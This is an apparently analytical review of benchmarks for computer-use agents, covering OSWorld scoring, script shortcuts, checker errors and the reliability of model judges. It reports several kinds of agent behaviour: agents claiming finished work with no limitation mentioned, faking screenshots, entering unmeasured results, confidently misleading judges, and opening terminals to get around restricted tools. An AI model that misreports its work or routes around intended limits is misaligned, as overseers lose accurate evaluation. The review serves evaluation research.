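An agent raises the curve by completing more tasks, and raises it earlier by using fewer steps. On single-application tasks, GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed slightly more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO but had a lower EQA (18.7% against 19.6%). Unlike OSWorld-Human's weighted efficiency score, EQA can be calculated without working out the shortest human route.

As defined, though, EQA depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose an agent has two tasks, each with a limit of ten steps. It completes the first in two steps and fails the second after ten, which gives an EQA of 45%. If the failed task comes first, the agent succeeds only after 12 of the 20 steps, and its EQA drops to 20% for the same work. Small differences in EQA therefore mean little unless every agent did the tasks in the same order.

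Success fell sharply when tasks involved several applications, from 26.6% to 8.8% for the best agent. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to poor memory across applications and missing actions, not perception or planning. Task length could also explain it. If the agent's success rate per step stayed the same, tasks 1.8 times as long would produce the same drop. Comparing tasks of equal length with and without a change of application would separate the two explanations.

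### Knowledge scores and task scores

GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of models from Alibaba, scored 75.5% on GUI Knowledge Bench, followed by OpenAI's o3 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three rank in a different order on whole tasks. In the table, the task scores come from Xu and colleagues, and the knowledge scores other than GUI-Owl-1.5's come from the GUI Knowledge Bench paper.

| Model | GUI Knowledge Bench | OSWorld-Verified |
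|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 75.5% | 56.5% (32B version) |
| o3 | 73.3% | 31.3% (OpenAI's computer-use agent) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.3% | 27.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.7% | 34.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower knowledge score than o3 but completed twice as many tasks. GUI-Owl-7B had the lowest knowledge score of the five models and also completed more tasks than o3. The correlation between knowledge score and task success is 0.56, but with only five models it would have to be about 0.88 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these results neither establish a link nor rule one out.

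Practice with similar questions may also have raised GUI-Owl-1.5's score on GUI Knowledge Bench without necessarily helping it use the same facts during a task. Xu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers made from software manuals, forums and tutorials. They also trained it to describe how the screen would change after an action, which is close to what the benchmark's questions about effects test.

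From GUI-Owl-7B to GUI-Owl-1.5, the knowledge score rose by 35 points and the task score by 22. Xu and colleagues also changed the underlying model, added many recorded tasks and used reinforcement learning in live environments, so the higher task score may not be due to knowledge. Giving written plans to an unchanged UI-TARS model raised its OSWorld score by up to six points. This tests the effect of extra information more directly, though a plan contains more than knowledge. An even better test would be to train two otherwise identical copies of one model, with the manuals and forums in the training data of only one.

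### Harnesses and shared training

Even scores for the same model vary with the test conditions. Kang and colleagues report 24.6% for UI-TARS-72B-DPO on OSWorld with 50 steps, while Xu and colleagues list 27.1% on OSWorld-Verified. This 2.5-point difference is almost as large as PrecogUI's 2.9-point lead over that model in the first comparison.

A single missing action can also widen the gap between two agents' scores. UI-TARS had no command for switching browser tabs in MMBench-GUI, so Wang and colleagues didn't run it on the 47 web tasks that involve several applications. The published average for UI-TARS-72B-DPO is consistent with the other systems' averages only if those 47 tasks count as failures. On the other 201 tasks, it completed 9.8% and GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 9.9%, so GPT-4o's lead of almost a point in the published averages comes almost entirely from tasks that UI-TARS-72B-DPO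 never attempted.

Shared training data can make scores rise together even when one ability doesn't cause the other. Developers often train a model on grounding items, questions and recorded tasks from the same applications. A new version may then improve on all the benchmarks, and comparing versions can't show which part of the training helped with whole tasks.

Scores on tests at the same level don't always move together either, which limits how well any single-click or knowledge score could predict task success in general. The 32-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 56.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 43.5% for the 2-billion version, but the two scored almost the same on AndroidWorld (69.8% and 67.9%). The 2-billion version beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12 points on AndroidWorld but trailed it by 19 on OSWorld-Verified.

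Results from two of OpenAI's newer models suggest that inaccurate clicking now accounts for a smaller share of failures. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of targets missed on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%. The share of credit the models failed to earn on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. This comparison covers only two models from one developer, but it fits the finding in OSWorld 2.0 that poor clicking causes only a minority of failures on long tasks.

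Larger studies within one framework would give firmer answers, because 20 models allow a much better estimate of a correlation than four or five, especially if they come from many developers. *GUI-CEval* tests 20 models on Chinese phone apps, measuring perception, planning, reflection, execution and evaluation separately, alongside whole tasks. Measuring recovery directly would require a different kind of test, in which a live task starts just after a wrong click, with the wrong dialog already open, and the agent is scored on whether it notices the mistake and corrects it.

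## Do task scores measure skill with the interface?

Comparing click accuracy with task success makes most sense if agents do the tasks by clicking, but in OSWorld they often don't have to. The checker examines the file or setting that the agent leaves behind, which the agent can often change with a typed command or a short program. A high score may therefore reflect programming ability more than skill with menus and buttons.

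### How much of OSWorld needs the screen?

Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark task by task to see whether its scores measure skill with the interface. One reviewer sorted all 361 tasks that don't use Google Drive, and a second checked a random sample of those judgements. Most of the published percentages count only the cases where the two agreed. The review is undated, but it reports top scores of almost 70%, which agents on Yutori's list first reached in October 2025.

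About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types text commands. In one, the user asks the agent to shut down a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer from the command line, so the agent is meant to use the terminal. In another, the agent has to install a Visual Studio Code extension from a file, which takes either one command or several clicks. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. The two groups make up about 160 tasks.

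These figures describe what an agent could do, and Epoch AI did not measure how often agents do it. The reviewers did see it happen, even with agents that had no tool for running code, because an agent limited to a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type into it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages, openpyxl and pandas, for a task that involved copying contact details from several documents into a spreadsheet. Yutori's list ranks models without "coding actions" separately, but that label only means the harness didn't offer those actions, and the models may still have run code.

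An experiment suggests that an agent can do much more than 45% of tasks without looking at the screen. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran OSWorld with a command-line agent that received no screenshots. It completed 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for an agent that used the same model and could see the screen, and it took about half as many steps. One likely reason is that programs keep many of their settings in files, so commands can change both documents and browser preferences.

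This limits what a high score shows about work on the screen. Suppose code can solve a share c of the tasks, and an agent completes a share s overall. If it completed every task that code can solve, its success rate on the others would be

(s − c) / (1 − c)

and this is the lowest rate consistent with its score. The best model without coding actions on Yutori's list, Claude Fable 5, completed 86.0%. If c is 45%, it must have completed at least 75% of the tasks that need the interface. If c is 79%, the minimum is only 33%. Its real success rate on those tasks may be far higher, but the OSWorld score can't establish that.

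### One spreadsheet task by script and by hand

In one task that Epoch AI describes, the agent has to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of an open LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet with the value from the cell above.

A script can do this in a few lines. The agent first finds out which file is open, perhaps from the title of the window. It then runs a Python program that goes through rows 2 to 30 from top to bottom and applies one rule to columns B to E:

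if cell (row, column) is blank, copy the value of cell (row − 1, column)

The program has to fill the blanks from top to bottom because, in a run of three, the second takes its value from the first. The program then saves the file, but Calc still shows the old version, so the agent should reload the file. Otherwise, a later save from the open window could overwrite the new values with the old ones.

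To fill the gaps by hand, the agent has to find each one in the screenshot. It drags from the last filled cell to the bottom of the gap and presses Ctrl+D, which copies the top cell into the rest of the selection. If there are 20 gaps, it needs about 20 drags and 20 key presses, and then it has to save the file. If one drag starts a row too low, the selection begins with a blank cell, so Ctrl+D copies the blank and the gap stays empty.

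Writing a script and filling the gaps by hand can produce the same file and earn the same score. The script requires the agent to identify the file and write a correct loop, while the manual route requires the agent to read a grid, drag accurately and keep track of which gaps it has filled. An agent that could not drag might still pass this task every time by writing the script.

### Guessing what the user meant

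Some OSWorld tasks are difficult mainly because the instruction is unclear. One asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, the centre and the left, respectively. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes are grouped into one object, so "the first textbox" could mean the group or only its top box. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. The reviewers found that people who knew the usual conventions for slides or code were less likely to call an instruction ambiguous.

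Epoch AI doesn't give a percentage for ambiguous tasks, but suggests that they make up no more than 28%, because people completed 72% of the tasks in the original study. That limit is not reliable, because people may have passed some ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and about 10% depend on live websites. In one of the tasks that use live websites, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. The checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor rearranges the page.

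The benchmark's builders keep repairing such problems, which makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Epoch AI reports that the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and checkers, and that the builders have since changed about another 10% of the instructions, but XLANG Lab says it changed mainly the checkers. Either way, an agent that scores three points higher than last year's may be better, or the builders may have fixed ten tasks that nobody could pass.

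### Office work without any shortcuts

Artificial Analysis set up its 52 office tasks so that agents couldn't complete them with scripts. The files were in a OneDrive folder, and the agent had no terminal, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Microsoft's web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint draw much of their interface as an image, so an agent can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code either. The agent had 15 browser tools, such as clicking at a point and sending key presses, plus one tool for running several actions together and another for finishing. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

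The top scores of 98% are average credit per task, not the share of tasks finished. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for all the points Claude Opus 5.5 lost and more than 90% of those GPT-6 Astra lost. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. A loss of about two points over 52 tasks equals the credit for about one task, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have earned about half the combined credit on the two line-following tasks.

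Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. This result is much better evidence of skill with the interface than an OSWorld score, at least for short jobs in familiar office programs. It also weakens the suspicion that the best models do well on OSWorld mainly because they can write scripts.

Misread values caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Reading the screen is part of using an interface, so these models had a weakness in interface skill even when they operated the controls without error. Trying again helped only partly, since for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

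Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of a limitation. The 400 leave out all the perfect attempts, which were the great majority for the best models, so 87% is not the share of such reports that are false.

Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks without a browser, giving the models the files and a tool for running code. The top models scored two to three points higher, probably in large part because a program reads the exact number in a cell. Attempts also cost much less, at $0.94 instead of $2.90 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about $0.09 instead of $0.17 for GPT-6.1 Terra. On a set of longer banking tasks, using code cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

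### Adding tools to OSWorld

Some agents are given a set of ready-made tools, rather than being free to write any code or limited to the screen. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 such tools to OSWorld. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to other software. At each step, the agent could call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. For example, it could install a Visual Studio Code extension with one tool call, while doing so by hand takes at least four steps.

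To make the tools, Jia and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write code for every OSWorld task and turned the 72 working solutions into tools. They added 192 existing tools, then removed duplicates and tools that would serve only one task. They judged that 250 of the 361 tasks could be done more efficiently with at least one of the remaining tools.

The table shows success rates with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

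| Model | Mouse and keyboard only | With tools as well | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 points |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 points |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were among the weakest models with the mouse and keyboard, and they gained the most from tools. In one task, the agent had to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet. Gemini failed to select the column without tools, but with them it created the sheet, copied the data and switched to the new sheet to check the result. Tools narrowed Claude Sonnet 4's lead over o3 from 27 points to 18, so a score with tools partly hides how badly a model handles the screen.

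Jia and colleagues conclude that models use tools too little, because even the highest "tool invocation rate" was 36.3%. Their formula doesn't support this very well:

TIR = (nₜ + n_g) / (Nₜ + N_g)

Here Nₜ is the number of tasks where a tool would help, and nₜ is how many of those the agent completed with a tool. N_g is the number of other tasks, and n_g is how many of those it completed without one. A failed task lowers the rate whether or not the agent used a tool, so the rate cannot exceed the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate and completed 43.3% of the tasks, which means it made the expected choice in 84% of the tasks it completed. The formula also guarantees some of the correlation the paper reports between tool use and success.

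### The same tasks through the screen and by command

Several teams have given agents the same tasks by both routes. The table includes only comparisons in which the same model worked both ways.

| Source | Tasks | Model | Through the screen | By command or code | What the second agent could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | OSWorld | Same model for both | 77.3% | 79.1% | Command line |
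| Artificial Analysis | 52 office tasks | Top models | 97% to 98% | 2 to 3 points higher | Any code |
| *OpenComputer* | 343 desktop tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% | Ready-made commands and any code |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | 440 desktop tasks | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Ready-made commands only |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | 440 desktop tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | Ready-made commands only |

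Agents that could write their own code did about as well as agents that worked through the screen. In the third comparison, *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 14 applications whose tasks suit a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed somewhat fewer tasks by command line than on the screen, but it averaged 141 seconds per task instead of 622.

Agents restricted to ready-made commands did far worse. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave screen and command-line agents the same goals, starting states and checkers, with instructions worded to favour neither route. The command-line agents had to use a published set of commands for each application and were told not to edit files directly. In the paper's main comparison, between the best agent of each kind, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% using the screen and GPT-5.5 scored 48.2% using commands. Because GPT-5.5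 is the newer and stronger model, this gap is smaller than the one found when the same model uses both routes.

Much of that difference came from the commands themselves, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, screen agents could add a track of chapter labels through the menus, but the commands did not reliably create one in the saved project. The commands worked better for a four-page diagram in draw.io because they could create pages and labelled shapes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps.

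Zhou and colleagues then repaired the commands, and GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 69.3%. They used the checkers to find what was missing, so they treat this figure as an upper limit rather than a fair result for ordinary use.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 63.9% of Zhou and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks on the screen and 5.6% by command. This seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding that spreadsheet tasks are especially easy to script, but the script for filling blank cells edits the file directly, which the command-line agents were not allowed to do. "Command-line agent" can mean one free to write any program or one limited to a fixed set of commands, and results for one kind are weak evidence about the other.

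Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the screen agent failed because it didn't know the steps. They rewrote 176 tasks to include the menu paths and the order of actions. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, though the average time fell by a fifth. Written plans had raised the much weaker UI-TARS model's score on OSWorld by up to six points. GPT-5.4 probably knew most of the procedures already or could work them out, so its failures had more to do with carrying them out.

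### Which routes should count?

One view is that a benchmark should credit any method that produces the right result. Someone who wants the blank cells filled has no reason to care whether the agent dragged the mouse or ran a loop, and a benchmark that forbids the loop may rank a slow, expensive agent above a better one. Wei and colleagues note that a checker that reads the final state can score agents that use different interfaces. Jia and colleagues object to comparing an agent that has tools with one that has only a mouse and keyboard, and their remedy is to give every agent the same tools.

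Li, Zhou and colleagues go further and build tasks meant to require both routes. In one, the agent notices a surge of errors on a website's dashboard, edits the server's configuration file and checks the dashboard again. The best agent passed 41.2% of the 114 tasks, while no model tested with only one route passed more than 3.5%. The gap overstates how much the tasks require both routes, because the screen-only agents failed when their screenshots filled the model's memory, which a better harness might have prevented.

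Even this benchmark gives no credit to an agent that fakes a screenshot or enters a result it never measured. Its judge checks the whole trajectory instead of only the final files, which lowered GPT-5.5's pass rate from 53.5% to 33.3%.

The opposing view is that a benchmark should isolate use of the interface. Zhou and colleagues argue that when an agent can mix screenshots, scripts and direct edits, it is hard to tell which one produced its success. Lu and colleagues add that longer tasks may not be a better test of screen skills, because a program can shorten them. They prefer short tasks that require the agent to move the mouse and learn from what happens on the screen.

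The two kinds of test suit different decisions. A company that will let an agent run code on its own files should look at results by any permitted route, along with the cost and time. The isolated score is the relevant one for software that the agent can reach only through a screen, such as a program on a remote desktop. Developers also need the isolated score to tell whether new training improved a model's vision or clicking, because better programming could raise the score by any permitted route.

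Results from both kinds of test are hard to compare in one ranking. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the main official results on OSWorld 2.0 typically come from agents that use only the graphical interface, while the paper's own agent can also run commands on the same 108 tasks. A higher score for that agent could come from better use of the screen, better use of commands, or both.

Isolating skill with the interface also requires blocking other routes, not just telling the agent to avoid them. Zhou and colleagues relied on prompts to keep agents to their permitted route, whereas Artificial Analysis gave its browser agents no way to run code. A tester could similarly remove the terminal and other ways of running code from OSWorld's virtual machine, leave out the tasks meant to need them, and run the same agent on the remaining tasks in both the restricted and unrestricted versions.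 Apart from chance variation, the tasks it completes only in the unrestricted version are the ones where it depended on code.

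## When a run fails, is the failure real, and what caused it?

A failed run lowers an agent's score by the same amount whether the agent made a mistake, the checker rejected good work, or the task was impossible. To separate these cases, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concluded in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong.

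### Checking 150 recorded failures

The sample has 57 runs by three agents on OSWorld-Verified and 93 web runs from a collection that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) published with *AgentRewardBench*. The web runs cover WebArena, VisualWebArena (similar tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (office procedures in the business platform ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions that require searching the open web). The audit drew runs in turn from each agent or type of application, so that none dominated.

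Each run was labelled a real failure, a checker error, a broken task, or unclear. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all 150 runs and named a cause for each real failure. They disagreed about the label or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 and 30 of the other 76, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. The audit used the groups' label where they agreed and a majority vote where they didn't. For the remaining 46 runs, it kept the answer the two models had agreed on.

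| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

In one WebArena task, a checker error failed an agent that had correctly listed which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. Other tasks were broken. In an AssistantBench question about places to eat, the agent got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) from another. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

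The 95% interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. WebArena's true rate could be from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's could be as high as 14%, even though no errors were found in 24 runs.

The interval also leaves out disagreement about what counts as an error. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers labelled, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one of the human groups found 20.2%. The two human groups gave the same label 85.6% of the time, which sounds high, but most of the runs were real failures, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

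κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human groups' κ was 0.59. It would probably be higher on an ordinary sample, since these 104 runs include every run on which the models had disagreed.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

The share of recorded failures that are wrong should rise as agents improve. Suppose a checker rejects good work on 4% of tasks, whichever agent does them. If an agent is marked as failing 40% of the tasks, a tenth of those failures would be wrong, close to the audit's 10.7% for checker errors. If it is marked as failing only 14%, as Claude Fable 5 is on OSWorld-Verified, the share would be 29%. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, but that is a share of tasks, not failures, so it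 needn't match the audit's figure.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often a checker passes bad work. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts passed an average of 38% of the four agents' runs on WebArena, while the official checker passed 26%. The experts agreed with 79% of the checker's passes, so the checker wrongly passed 5% to 6% of all runs and wrongly failed about 18%. The wrongly failed runs make up 24% of its recorded failures, close to the audit's 22%.

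The two kinds of error therefore cancel only partly, and WebArena's checker understated what these agents could do. The checker also scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), whereas the experts scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%).

Expert verdicts also depend on how success is defined. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 runs that the experts had passed and would have failed eight of them under the paper's guidelines.

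### Causes of the 122 real failures

For each real failure, the audit records the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| Stage | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | Repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8), checked badly or not at all (4) | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | Kept replanning without finding an alternative (20), departed from the instruction (18), relied on a feature that does not exist (5) | 43 | 35.2% |
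| Execution and grounding | Chose the wrong control or place (9), gave an action invalid details or lacked the action (6), lost earlier information (2) | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other | Outside the three stages | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | Evidence fits more than one stage | 8 | 6.6% |

The most common cause of failure was repeating an action that did nothing. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". An agent like this has a recovery rate near zero, and clicking more accurately would not help it. Dong, Ma and colleagues suggest that a simple program could find such runs by looking for repeated actions between identical screens. They haven't tested one, and it would have to allow for slow-loading pages.

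Feedback failures slightly outnumber planning failures, but that order is uncertain. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't think of anything else to do, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action had no effect. The two kinds of repetition account for 56 of the 122 failures, and moving three runs from feedback to planning would put planning first. Agreement between the two models on causes was only κ = 0.41, so a shift of that size is quite possible. It is safer to conclude that planning and feedback together caused far more failures than poor execution did.

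A different rule for assigning causes can give very different percentages. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports reasoning or planning errors in 86% of failed runs, but its annotators could assign several causes to the same run.

### Following a run through its subgoals

OSWorld-Pro, the subgoal benchmark from September 2026, records what happens at every step of a run instead of one cause per failure. The 2,814 subgoals in its 305 tasks mostly have to be done in order. In one task, the agent must build a spreadsheet with a bar chart, write a report with a table based on the spreadsheet, and make a presentation that includes the chart. If the agent never makes the chart, it can't finish the slide that needs it.

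Annotators labelled each step of earlier agents' runs, producing 67,264 labels. They recorded which subgoal the step aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. In the guidelines' example, an agent clicks the New Slide button to add a slide. The click makes progress if it moves the agent closer to having the slide, and completes the subgoal only if the slide now exists. Each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours.

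GPT-5.6 Sol then judged new runs by 14 models, reading each trajectory in a single request. A task counts as completed if the agent met every subgoal that people considered possible.

| Model | All tasks | Less common applications | Four or more applications | Unfamiliar desktops | Possible subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% | 85.6% |
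| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 48.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% | 58.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% | 52.5% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol met many more subgoals. If all tasks were equally long, the share of subgoals missing from an average unfinished task would be

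(1 − subgoals met) / (1 − tasks completed)

This comes to 0.144 / 0.243, or 59%, for Claude Opus 5 and 0.069 / 0.252, or 27%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a typical task with nine subgoals, Claude Opus 5 would leave five or six undone when it failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol would leave two or three. Claude Opus 5 didn't necessarily make more mistakes, because when subgoals depend on each other, one early mistake can make all the later subgoals impossible to complete.

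OSWorld's scores would not show this difference because the benchmark gives almost no credit for unfinished work. The difference doesn't make either model better overall. Each model had one run, and a score near 75% on 305 tasks has a margin of error of about ±5 points.

The fixed order of subgoals also has a drawback. Under the labelling rules, a step can count only towards the current subgoal or the next one, so an agent that sensibly wrote the report before the spreadsheet would be hard to score.

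### Unfamiliar desktops, clicks and drags

The 79 tasks on unfamiliar desktops run on versions of Linux such as Fedora and Alpine, or with graphical interfaces that look and work differently from OSWorld's. The models with downloadable weights did worst there. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 66.7% of the tasks with less common applications but 32.9% of the tasks on unfamiliar desktops. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on unfamiliar desktops than elsewhere. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that the weaker models were trained mostly on OSWorld's standard desktop. That is plausible, but the categories contain different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

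For each type of action, the next table gives the share of steps that made progress towards a possible subgoal. The last two columns give the average number of steps the model spent on each subgoal it completed and on each possible subgoal it attempted but failed to complete.

| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll | Steps per success | Steps per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
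| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 72.4% | 53.9% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 7.3 | 19.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 48.1% | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 21.2 | 64.3 |

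Every model in the table did worst at dragging and moving the pointer, which single-click tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro don't measure. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor by 33 points on these actions and by only 6 on clicks.

These percentages reflect more than accuracy. An accurate click on the wrong menu makes no progress, and under the labelling rules, most checking of finished work doesn't count as progress either. GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.7% for the keyboard therefore doesn't mean that it mistyped a quarter of the time.

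The trajectories in *OSWorld-Pro* show directly that MiniMax M3 often chose the right control but clicked beside it, for instance when trying to close a window. The model scored 75.2% on OSWorld, 46 points higher than on OSWorld-Pro. Missed clicks have more chances to cause problems in longer tasks. MiniMax M3 took an average of 201 of the 250 permitted steps, so many of its runs probably ended at the limit.

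A mismatch between the model and the harness could also be the cause. It is odd that a model could complete three quarters of OSWorld's tasks if it had such trouble closing a window. Kimi K3's low figure for clicks is also hard to reconcile with its perfect score on the task that required moving the cursor over hidden messages. Kimi K3 also puts several actions into each step, which may make its steps harder to label.

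### Why the two studies differ on clicking

The audit found that aiming at the wrong control or place caused only 9 of 122 real failures, but missed clicks appear to be a serious problem for MiniMax M3 in *OSWorld-Pro*. This seems surprising, because the audit's agents are older, and older models generally click less accurately.

Of the 122 real failures, 75 came from web agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Most of these agents probably worked from a text description of the page and didn't have to choose where to click on a screenshot. GPT-4o located only 2.9% of the controls in MMBench-GUI, yet experts judged 42.3% of its WebArena runs successful, which would be very unlikely if it had been choosing points on a screenshot. Llama 3.3 can't process images at all. Weaknesses in planning and in noticing errors were therefore more visible in these agents than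 any weakness in locating controls.

The strongest models of 2026 work from screenshots and click well, and they seem less prone to the repetition that dominates the audit. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 10.5 steps on each achievable subgoal it failed, compared with 64.3 for MiniMax M3. Strong models still waste effort at times: in one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the task. On OSWorld 2.0's longer jobs, strong agents also failed mainly because they lost track of the work, and poor clicking caused only a minority of failures.

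MiniMax M3 falls in between because it has to aim, does so unreliably, and then repeats its misses. The two studies might describe the same failure differently. If the model misses a close button and clicks the same spot 20 more times, the audit could attribute the failure to the model not noticing its miss, while *OSWorld-Pro* would record 21 clicks that made no progress.

### How reliable are model judges?

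Both studies rely partly on models to judge runs, as do several of the benchmarks covered earlier. *OSReward* tests how well models do this, using 1,019 runs labelled by people. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of 27 judges, agreeing with the human verdict 89.7% of the time. On the 284 hardest runs it agreed 69.7% of the time, about the same as a judge that marked every run as a failure would have.

About two thirds of the judges' errors were passing a task that the agent had left incomplete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's written account of its work. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Giving the judge three final screenshots instead of five changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as running the same judge again on the same input (6% to 9%). An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead a judge even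 when the screenshots show that it failed.

To see the effect on scores, suppose an agent really completes a share s of its tasks, and the judge passes a share a of the real successes and rejects a share b of the real failures. The agent's reported score is

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

| Judge | Real successes passed (a) | Real failures rejected (b) | Score for an agent that really completes 20% | Score for an agent that really completes 80% |
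|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 44% | 84% |

Both judges score the weak agent too high, and GPT-4o more than doubles its score. The real gap between the two agents is 60 points, but it shrinks to 48 with the better judge and 39 with the other. The calculation assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every agent, which is unlikely if some agents' failures are harder to spot.

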